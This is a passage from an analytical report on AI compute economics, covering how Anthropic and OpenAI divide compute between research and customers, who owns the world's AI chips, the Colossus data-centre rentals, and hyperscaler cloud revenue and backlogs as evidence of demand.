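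Anthropic's research share needs a different explanation, because its revenue was about 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If a developer needs more compute for each extra customer, that growth should push the research share down. But Anthropic's cost of revenue rose only 135% over the same period, so the cost of serving customers fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. That matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's margin on inference at more than 70% in May 2026, up from 38%, and later at above 85% for one model, Opus 4.8, R&D World reports.

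The change is large enough to reverse the division of compute between research and customers. If serving customers had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the 2025 estimate, Anthropic would have needed $9.8 billion to serve them in the first half of 2026, more than its entire compute bill.

A company that believes more computing produces better models would use chips freed by more efficient inference for research, and Anthropic appears to have done so. But it may not have done this deliberately, since research also gets any computing that customers turn out not to need, as in Amodei's toy example.

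### A more expensive third quarter

Anthropic's later spending is harder to explain as leftover capacity. According to Sacra, its compute expense rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.863 billion in the third. That is an increase of more than 75%, while revenue rose by 47%. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute expense equaled 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Compute accounts for about $4.3 billion of that increase.

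Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the quarter's total on compute under short-term commitments. In its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, the company explained that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its actual computing capacity therefore grew more slowly than its bill. The filing's wording doesn't give the size of the premium, but suppose that Anthropic paid twice its usual price. The $5.0 billion then bought what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract. At long-term prices, the quarter's bill would have been about $7.4 billion, a third higher than in the second quarter. (This assumes that Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. If it did, capacity grew faster.)

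Anthropic's division of computing between research and customers could have changed substantially in the third quarter. If serving customers still cost 15% of revenue, it accounted for about $2.5 billion, or a quarter of the compute bill. If Anthropic used all its short-term compute for customers, serving them accounted for at least half the bill.

Anthropic had been using most of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, so it could have made more room for them by cutting research. Instead it rented extra capacity at a premium, which suggests that it valued the research at more than the premium price. This holds even if the rented chips went to research, because Anthropic could have saved the money by doing less of it. If Anthropic could have switched chips quickly between research and serving customers, the decision to rent is stronger evidence of a belief in scaling than research's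 share of compute alone.

Developers may protect their research budgets partly because of competition. On OpenRouter, leading models lose half their share of revenue within about twelve weeks, so a developer could keep funding research mainly to avoid falling behind. It would still have to believe that more research compute produces better models.

### When research is also inference

Some of the spending classed as research pays for inference, the same kind of computing used to serve customers. For example, researchers run inference to generate synthetic data.

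Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on inference, because the model has to generate attempts before a grading system can score them. Only the next step, adjusting the model's weights, is training in the narrow sense.

Generating attempts can take most of the chip time in reinforcement learning, as a rough calculation shows. As a rule of thumb, training on a token (a word or part of a word) takes about three times as many calculations as generating one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that chips are only a quarter as efficient when they generate text as when they train. Each token then takes four units of chip time to generate and three to train on, so generating attempts takes 57% of the total. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, the share rises to 84%. Denain and Wu also assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference.

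An AI developer's own staff use inference too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic would normally record the computing as cost of revenue when a customer's engineer asks Claude to fix a bug, but as research and development when an Anthropic researcher asks for the same fix, although the chips do identical work.

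Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute its staff use this way, but even an impressive project can cost little. Sacra describes one in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the highest price Sacra lists for Anthropic's models, those tokens would cost a customer about $10,500. Anthropic would need to run roughly 95,000 such projects to use $1 billion of compute at that price. Its coding agents may well run at that scale, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data seem more likely to account for billions of dollars of inference.

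Inference could easily take most of a developer's compute even if serving customers takes only a small part. Serving customers accounted for about 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If a third of the rest went to inference for research, inference took about 51% of the bill in total. A large order of inference chips therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer expects many more customers.

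### Whether research spending is a bet on larger runs

Research budgets could keep growing even if final training runs stayed the same size, for example because a developer wanted to learn how to get a stronger model from the same amount of compute. If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of research compute at Anthropic as at the other three developers, Anthropic spent $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion on them in the first half of 2026, or 7% to 16% of its compute bill. Nobody has shown that Anthropic follows the same pattern, but final runs would have to take a far larger share of its research compute than they did elsewhere to account for most of that bill.

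Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the November amendment, the company warned that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic could pursue this plan by running many more agents and experiments, without a record-sized training run, and still be acting on the scaling belief.

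The small share of computing that goes to final training runs can also understate how much a developer spends on pursuing larger models. Developers run many experiments to find out whether a method will work at a larger scale before they risk money on the full run. If a company spends $900 million on such tests and $100 million on the final run, the run takes only 10% of the budget, but the company may have spent the whole $1 billion because it wanted a larger model. A better estimate would include the experiments that the developer would cancel if it gave up on larger runs. It would probably keep tests of new reinforcement learning tasks and cancel those designed to predict the behavior of a much larger model.

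Unreleased models create a similar problem. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI counts final runs only for models that the company released or announced, so a very large run that failed would be counted among other research costs, even though the estimate is meant to measure such bets. Denain and Wu also leave out models that a company served to customers without releasing them publicly, but they doubt that this omission changes their results much.

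Timing can also distort the comparison. A developer may concentrate its chips on a final training run for a few months and then return to experiments, so accounts covering six months could include most of a large run or none of it. The 2024 figures for OpenAI cover a full year, but GPT-4.5 alone probably makes up most of the estimated cost of final training runs.

### Why the accounts give only part of the answer

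Accountants sort costs by business purpose, so an income statement can separate spending on customers from spending on research, but not pretraining from reinforcement learning. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the way a company groups its costs affects what a reader can learn from them. For example, one company might count inference for free users as a cost of delivering its service, while another might count it as marketing. If an outsider then counted everything outside cost of revenue as research, the two companies' research shares would differ. Cost of revenue can also include expenses other than compute. If Anthropic's does, customers used less than 27% of its compute.

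Spending also becomes a poorer measure of computing power as prices change. Anthropic's compute bill has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Those rates reflect both the amount of compute and its price. If a developer rents expensive chips to serve customers and uses cheaper contracted chips for research, its spending will overstate the share of compute that goes to customers.

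Anthropic's future accounts may be harder to compare with its past ones. Until now it has rented nearly all its compute, so it has recorded the expense as it used the machines. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that Anthropic plans to buy some of the chips for data centers that other companies operate. It would pay for those chips upfront but spread the expense over their useful lives, as the hyperscalers do. Its cash spending could then jump well before its reported compute expense, even if the division between research and customers stayed the same.

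## Who uses the world's AI chips and what the sites are built for

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the AI compute in the world's data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Training leading models can therefore account for only part of the compute that companies have installed. The five developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, an independent company until SpaceX acquired it in February 2026).

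### Each developer's share

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into a number of Nvidia H100s. Google's TPUv7, the example in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running at that point. The table compares that total with the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

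| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
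| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |
| Total | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips took six months to come into use, only about 12 million would be running, and OpenAI's share would be almost 15%. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, to roughly 1.3 million and 0.8 million, because Epoch AI derives them from the chips that their parent companies bought. The five would then have about 5.7 million together, or 47% of the total.

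These estimates count the chips available to each developer, some of which may have been idle. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to a quarter.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly firm because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. By its figures, a gigawatt of H100 servers provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while a gigawatt of newer GB200 servers provides about 1.2 million. That is why OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025 while its electrical capacity only tripled. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending into chips at typical rental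 prices and got 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have been biased about a competitor, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error.

DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't publish how many of its chips DeepMind gets. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Alphabet's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. This division rents chips to outsiders, but it also sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind and its models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

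3.4 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million.

DeepMind's overall share of Google's compute could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

Epoch AI puts the lab's share of Meta's chips at between 33% and 80%, and the range has a similar cause. Meta uses many of its chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but spending on the core business includes items unrelated to AI. If AI took 70% of the capex and the core business took 51%, recommendation systems could have used as little as 30% of the AI money, or far more.

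The rest of the world's AI compute goes partly to these recommendation systems and to Google's other services. According to Epoch AI, other likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies running openly available models, and people working on images, biology and robotics. Many of them rent chips from a cloud company, which gives hyperscalers a reason to build even if none of these customers ever trains a leading model.

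### How much of the building frontier training can explain

If all five developers had used three quarters of their compute for research, about OpenAI's share in 2024, research would have taken about 29% of the world's AI compute. If final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of that research compute, as they did at the three developers with estimates, they used only about 3% to 7% of the world's total. The true figures are probably lower, since OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

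The five developers matter more for explaining the latest capex than their share of all installed chips suggests. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If the three-month delay held throughout, about 5.3 million H100-equivalents were running at the start of the year, and the five developers had about 1.5 million of them, or 27%. They gained 4.7 million of the 10.7 million added during the year, or about 44%. Those chips served customers as well as research, and the uncertainty about DeepMind and Meta applies to these figures too.

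Their share has probably grown since then. Epoch AI hasn't made a formal estimate for the end of 2026, but it cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by then. With more efficient chips, that would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier. If the world's stock of compute triples again, the two companies' combined share would rise from about 18% to 24%.

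The world's supply of AI chips is growing quickly too. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, more than OpenAI's whole supply at the end of 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The hyperscalers' construction would then depend mostly on these two tenants, and neither could keep growing faster than the industry for long.

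### What training and inference need from a site

In pretraining, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The groups combine their results before starting the next step, so the slowest group determines how long each step takes.

If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes to store, two sites training it together would each have to send the other about two terabytes after every step. That would take ten seconds over a connection carrying 1.6 terabits per second, which is thousands of times as fast as a good home connection. Developers can shorten the wait by compressing the data or exchanging it less often. Several linked sites can train one model, but only if the owner has paid for very fast connections and software that can handle the delay.

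A developer can finish a training run faster at a site with more chips. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If each H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, 100,000 of them would need about 145 days for a run that size, and 500,000 would need about 29. A developer that plans much larger runs has to find more chips that can work together, use faster ones, or wait longer.

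During inference, the chips first read a customer's request and then write the answer one token at a time. Reading is limited mainly by how fast the chips can calculate, but memory is the main limit on writing because the chips have to fetch the model's weights again for each token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes per second, so each fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A fetch takes the same time for one customer or several hundred, so the operator serves many customers at once to spread that time across them.

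Long requests reduce this advantage because the chips also have to fetch stored data about all the text the model has already processed in each conversation. Epoch AI estimated that if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips had run Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have generated 20 billion tokens per second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000. AI agents often work with long inputs because they reread code, documents and their own earlier steps, so running them takes far more hardware per token than running short chats.

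An owner can serve most chatbot and agent users from a remote site with cheap power, because distance adds almost nothing to the time a reply takes. A signal in optical fiber takes about 40 milliseconds to reach a data center 4,000 kilometers away and return. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 29 seconds at 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's example. Delay matters more in a spoken conversation or for controlling a robot.

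A good training site can also do inference, but small sites scattered around the country are hard to combine for a large pretraining run. An outsider can learn more about a site's purpose from its network than from the size of its buildings. A company that only wanted to run inference for customers could do without most of the fast links between racks, so paying for them suggests that the company wants at least the option to train.

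### What particular sites and chips reveal

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, part of Project Rainier, looks well suited to training. Amazon built it for Anthropic and filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. At the end of 2025 it had about 700,000 of these chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s and roughly 40% of all the compute available to Anthropic. By mid-2026 the campus had grown to the equivalent of almost 700,000 H100s, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion.

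So many identical chips in one place would suit a very large training run, but Anthropic could also divide them among experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Public estimates of the site's size don't show how Anthropic uses it. In any case, Amazon is responding to one customer's order.

A site's size is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. In late 2024, for example, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that it said it would use to train leading models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips, about a third as many, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Meta may have used the other chips for experiments and smaller models, or kept the run small because of technical problems.

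The most common chips are even weaker evidence of what a site is built for. Google uses TPUs for DeepMind and rents them to other developers, including Anthropic. The owner of 110,000 Nvidia GB200s could use them all for one training run, or run a separate copy of a trillion-weight model on each of about 1,500 racks.

Small changes between generations of chips are more informative. Nvidia's GB300 rack fetches data from memory no faster than the GB200 rack it follows, but it has about 50% more memory and can do 50% more 4-bit calculations per second. These less precise calculations are especially useful for inference, and the extra memory lets an operator serve more customers with long conversations. Nvidia appears to have expected its customers to care a great deal about running models. The standard measure of computing power misses both improvements because it counts 8-bit calculations,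 so it rates both chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long inputs. Its memory is cheaper and slower than that of Nvidia's main chips, because reading depends more on calculation than on memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the chip as an early sign that running agents will require more specialized hardware. The balance between calculation and memory varies widely with the kind of agent and model, so an operator might want several kinds of chip.

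Compared with an order for GB300s, a large order for chips like Rubin CPX would be much better evidence that the buyer expects to run a lot of inference, because the buyer would be giving up some ability to train models. It still wouldn't prove that the buyer expects people to use AI more, since training with reinforcement learning also needs inference.

### Capacity for agents is growing faster than raw compute

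Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

A test by the research firm Artificial Analysis helps explain the gap. It replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once per megawatt while keeping every agent above a minimum speed. Gentic.news reports that Nvidia's GB300 racks ran 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 system. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, the GB300 racks have only about 1.7 times the raw compute per megawatt.

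The 20-fold gain comes from one model under particular speed targets, and the account of it draws on Nvidia's own blog, so it probably isn't typical. But even a much smaller gain would make agent capacity grow faster than raw compute as companies install new racks.

This growth is consistent with the demand belief, since companies are acquiring equipment suited to serving paying users of agents. But it would also occur if every buyer cared only about training, because Nvidia designs the chips, and a company that wants its fastest training hardware gets the improved inference too. The estimate is strong evidence that the new capacity would be useful for inference, but much weaker evidence of why companies bought it.

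If the latest chips are unusually good at running agents, a training site is also easier to repurpose, because a company that loses interest in a large training run has valuable computing capacity to sell.

### Colossus, a training site with new tenants

Colossus, a group of data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, is the best public test of whether an owner can do this. xAI built it to develop its Grok models and later rented much of it to two competitors.

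The company converted an existing factory and had 100,000 chips working by September 2024. It brought this first cluster online in only 122 days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. By the end of 2025, the original site, Colossus 1, had about 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200). A second site, Colossus 2, had another 110,000 Blackwells, and that number had doubled by April 2026. Epoch AI now calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center.

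In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. Anthropic had limited how much its customers could use Claude. The contract also covers part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips. Its original terms set a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

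Google followed in June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 through June 2029, and described them as temporary capacity for business customers of its Gemini models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic and Google both cited customers as a reason for renting a site that xAI had built to develop Grok. But neither has to use the chips only for inference, and Anthropic could serve customers at Colossus while doing more research elsewhere.

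Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1 within the month, and SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the capacity. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue at SpaceX's AI division rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At the original price, Anthropic's payments would account for $3.75 billion of the third-quarter revenue. The division also earns revenue from the social network X and sales of Grok.

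SpaceX also got a high price. Google pays about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent if its chips are all Blackwells. Anthropic's original price works out at about $3.30, assuming that all the chips beyond Colossus 1 are Blackwells. Long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If Colossus cost the same, rent at these prices would cover construction in 15 to 21 months, not counting electricity and other running costs. In the earlier switching example, a fallback that good would justify building even if the company didn't believe in scaling.

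But the tenants haven't promised to stay that long. Either side could end Anthropic's original agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX apparently wanted to be able to take the chips back, which suggests it still saw value in using them for its own models. The same clause lets a tenant leave if it finds cheaper capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can give 90 days' notice from 2027.

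Anthropic has since expanded its agreements with SpaceX. It could pay as much as $120.5 billion through 2029 and expects to have all the capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors found that the parties can first give notice to end one agreement in January 2027 and the other in March. If Anthropic left as early as it could, it would owe between $12 billion and $19 billion from the start of December 2026, a small part of the maximum.

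The larger contract may also leave less computing capacity for Grok. At the original price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding Google's 280,000 would bring the total close to 1.6 million. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.8 million by early 2027, with roughly 280,000 more at Colossus 1. Anthropic may be getting fewer chips at a higher price per chip, and SpaceX may build faster than Epoch AI expected. Even so, SpaceX seems to be renting out much more than a small surplus.

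SpaceX was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while it sold capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Colossus 1 may also have become available because it was no longer useful for large training runs. SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report described by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

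Those faults would matter much less to a company running separate copies of a model, since one rack doesn't have to wait for another. Colossus 1 is good evidence that an owner can find another use for a disappointing training site. It is weaker evidence that an owner can later return that capacity to training, because SpaceX hasn't yet had to take the chips back.

SpaceX could also charge a premium because customers needed computing power immediately and new data centers take years to build, Moody's analyst Sean Cray told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Musk has suggested that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is about ten times what the Colossus sites provided in March 2026. SpaceX probably couldn't get the same price if larger training runs disappointed every developer at once.

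## Revenue, order backlogs and shortages as evidence of demand

Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Amazon and Microsoft still had customers waiting for capacity. People and businesses clearly want the computing that exists today. The evidence of demand is weaker for the data centers that will open in 2028, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least a fifth of the three companies' order backlogs, and both would have to grow a great deal to pay for what they have ordered.

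### Cloud sales and the shortage of capacity

The table gives each company's cloud revenue and its backlog, which is contracted revenue not yet delivered. Microsoft's figures come from its *FY27 Q1* release, and Amazon's come from D'Innocenzio and Bao. Alphabet's revenue comes from *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), and its backlog comes from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The last column divides the backlog by four times the quarter's revenue.

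| Company | Cloud revenue, third quarter 2026 | Growth in a year | Backlog, end of September | Backlog in years of current revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $63.9 billion | 30% | $677 billion | 2.6 |
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion | 3.1 |
| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | $568 billion | 4.6 |

The growth rates aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's total includes online office software. Azure, the part that rents out computing, grew 48%. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its TPU chips to customers who run them in their own buildings. A seller can usually record the full price of a machine as revenue on delivery but records rent over years, so these sales raise Google's growth rate for now. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said growth was also very strong without them.

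Jassy said in July that even a $220 billion budget wouldn't buy Amazon enough capacity for 2026, and that he expected another shortage in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly.

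Microsoft's sales of extra capacity are better evidence of demand than executives' statements, because executives have an obvious reason to describe demand as strong when investors are worried about spending. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that its engineers had got more work out of existing chips and that it had sold the extra capacity within the quarter. The same thing happened in the next quarter, and the prices Microsoft charged for using high-quality models were higher than it had expected, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). If Microsoft can raise both its volume and its prices, it probably does have customers waiting.

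A shortage shows only that customers want more than is available at the current price. Customers who fear missing out may order early, or from several suppliers at once, and cancel some of those orders when supplies improve. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent chips for research, so their experiments add to the shortage.

Components are scarce too, so some of the capex covers higher prices rather than more building, which makes it a poor measure of confidence. Millward reports that Amazon raised its 2026 budget by $20 billion in July because memory and other parts had become more expensive.

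Jassy thinks AWS will become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. From its current rate of $184 billion a year, it would have to grow 40% a year to get there in five years, but only 18% a year to get there in ten. Amazon would need far fewer data centers in the next few years on the slower path.

### What a backlog proves

A backlog is stronger evidence of demand than a forecast because the customers have signed contracts. But its size depends on how long those contracts run as well as how much computing customers want. A customer that uses $100 million of computing a year adds $100 million to the backlog if it signs for one year and $500 million if it signs for five. Customers have good reason to sign for longer when capacity is scarce, so a shortage can make backlogs grow faster than use. Construction delays also keep a backlog high, because revenue stays in it until the company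 delivers the service.

Microsoft's backlog fell from $678 billion at the end of June to $677 billion at the end of September, while Azure's growth rate rose from 43% to 48%. New commercial orders were 12% lower than a year earlier, when one very large Azure order had raised the total, 格隆汇 reports. Microsoft expected to turn only about 30% of the June backlog, or $203 billion, into revenue within a year. The backlog also includes commercial products that have little to do with AI data centers.

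A small backlog can be just as misleading. Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing businesses in the industry, but its backlog was about $10.8 billion at the end of June, less than its second-quarter revenue, because most of its customers pay for what they use.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic owe

Microsoft's July figures imply that OpenAI owed it at least $217 billion, or 32% of its backlog. The total backlog had grown 84% in a year, from about $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. The minimum assumes that OpenAI owed nothing a year earlier. In that case, other customers' contracts grew from $368 billion to $461 billion, and OpenAI owed the rest.

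If OpenAI already owed Microsoft money a year earlier, its current share is larger. If it owed $40 billion then, for example, its share would now be about $267 billion. These estimates are plausible because OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

Citing Anthropic's filing, Kahn reports that the company has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX's contracts are worth at most $120.5 billion, so Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft should receive at least $269 billion. Some of that may be missing from their backlogs because Anthropic can cancel some of its orders. Tully found that 70% of a broader group of Anthropic's contracts was binding. If the same share applies here, about $189 billion would count toward the three companies' backlogs.

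Together, the two developers would then owe $406 billion, or 22% of the three companies' combined backlog of $1.82 trillion. This is a rough minimum, since it leaves out anything OpenAI owes Amazon or Alphabet.

Microsoft's growth already depends heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own sales, and $24.1 billion in the year to June, dasTECHNO reports. Microsoft's cloud revenue in the third quarter was about $10.4 billion above its quarterly average for that year, and its revenue from OpenAI was about $4 billion above. If all the revenue from OpenAI counts as cloud revenue, OpenAI provided 16% of Microsoft's cloud revenue that quarter and almost 40% of the increase.

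Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft told analysts that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than the developers of leading models. Both figures can be right because Microsoft sells many cloud services besides AI. Nadella, who wants a broader set of business customers, was dismissive in October of growth that depends on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

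Part of what the two developers owe reflects their own belief in scaling, since they rent chips for research as well as for serving customers. If research takes between half and three quarters of their future capacity, it accounts for $200 billion to $300 billion of the $406 billion. If research stopped producing useful results, a developer could use the chips to serve customers instead, but it would have less reason to sign the next contract.

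Suppliers also help finance some of this demand, which weakens it as evidence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic.

Alphabet has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centers and power equipment, so it may have to pay if their tenants fail. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

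### What the developers earn

Anthropic's revenue is much better evidence of demand. It rose 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that about 80% came from businesses that pay according to use. Most of the revenue therefore reflects computing that customers used rather than promises about the future. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each by the time it filed, up from 950 in September 2025. Not all of this is final demand, though, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both buy Anthropic's models and supply its compute.

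Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. The table combines the quarterly figures that Anthropic has published with others derived from its half-year totals and growth rates.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Its compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 |
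| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.7 |

Anthropic's revenue rose almost 150% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it kept rising 47% a quarter, it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. But the company added about $3.10 of revenue for each extra dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, and only $1.30 in the third. Expensive short-term rentals explain some of the fall. Extra research would also lower the ratio, because it adds to costs before it produces anything to sell.

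OpenAI's accounts are less encouraging, with revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The $10 billion it brought Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 equals more than three quarters of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would have to triple its 2025 revenue just to cover Microsoft's share, and investors have to make up the difference until it does.

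Surveys of ordinary businesses show slower adoption than Anthropic's sales might suggest. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

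These surveys count a company that uses a chatbot occasionally the same as one that spends millions on agents, so they can miss rapid growth among a few heavy users. Haranas reports that Google Cloud has about 75 customers that each used at least 10 trillion tokens in a year. Low adoption leaves plenty of room for the growth that the demand belief requires. It could also mean that most businesses haven't found a use worth paying for, and the profit figures make that hard to dismiss.

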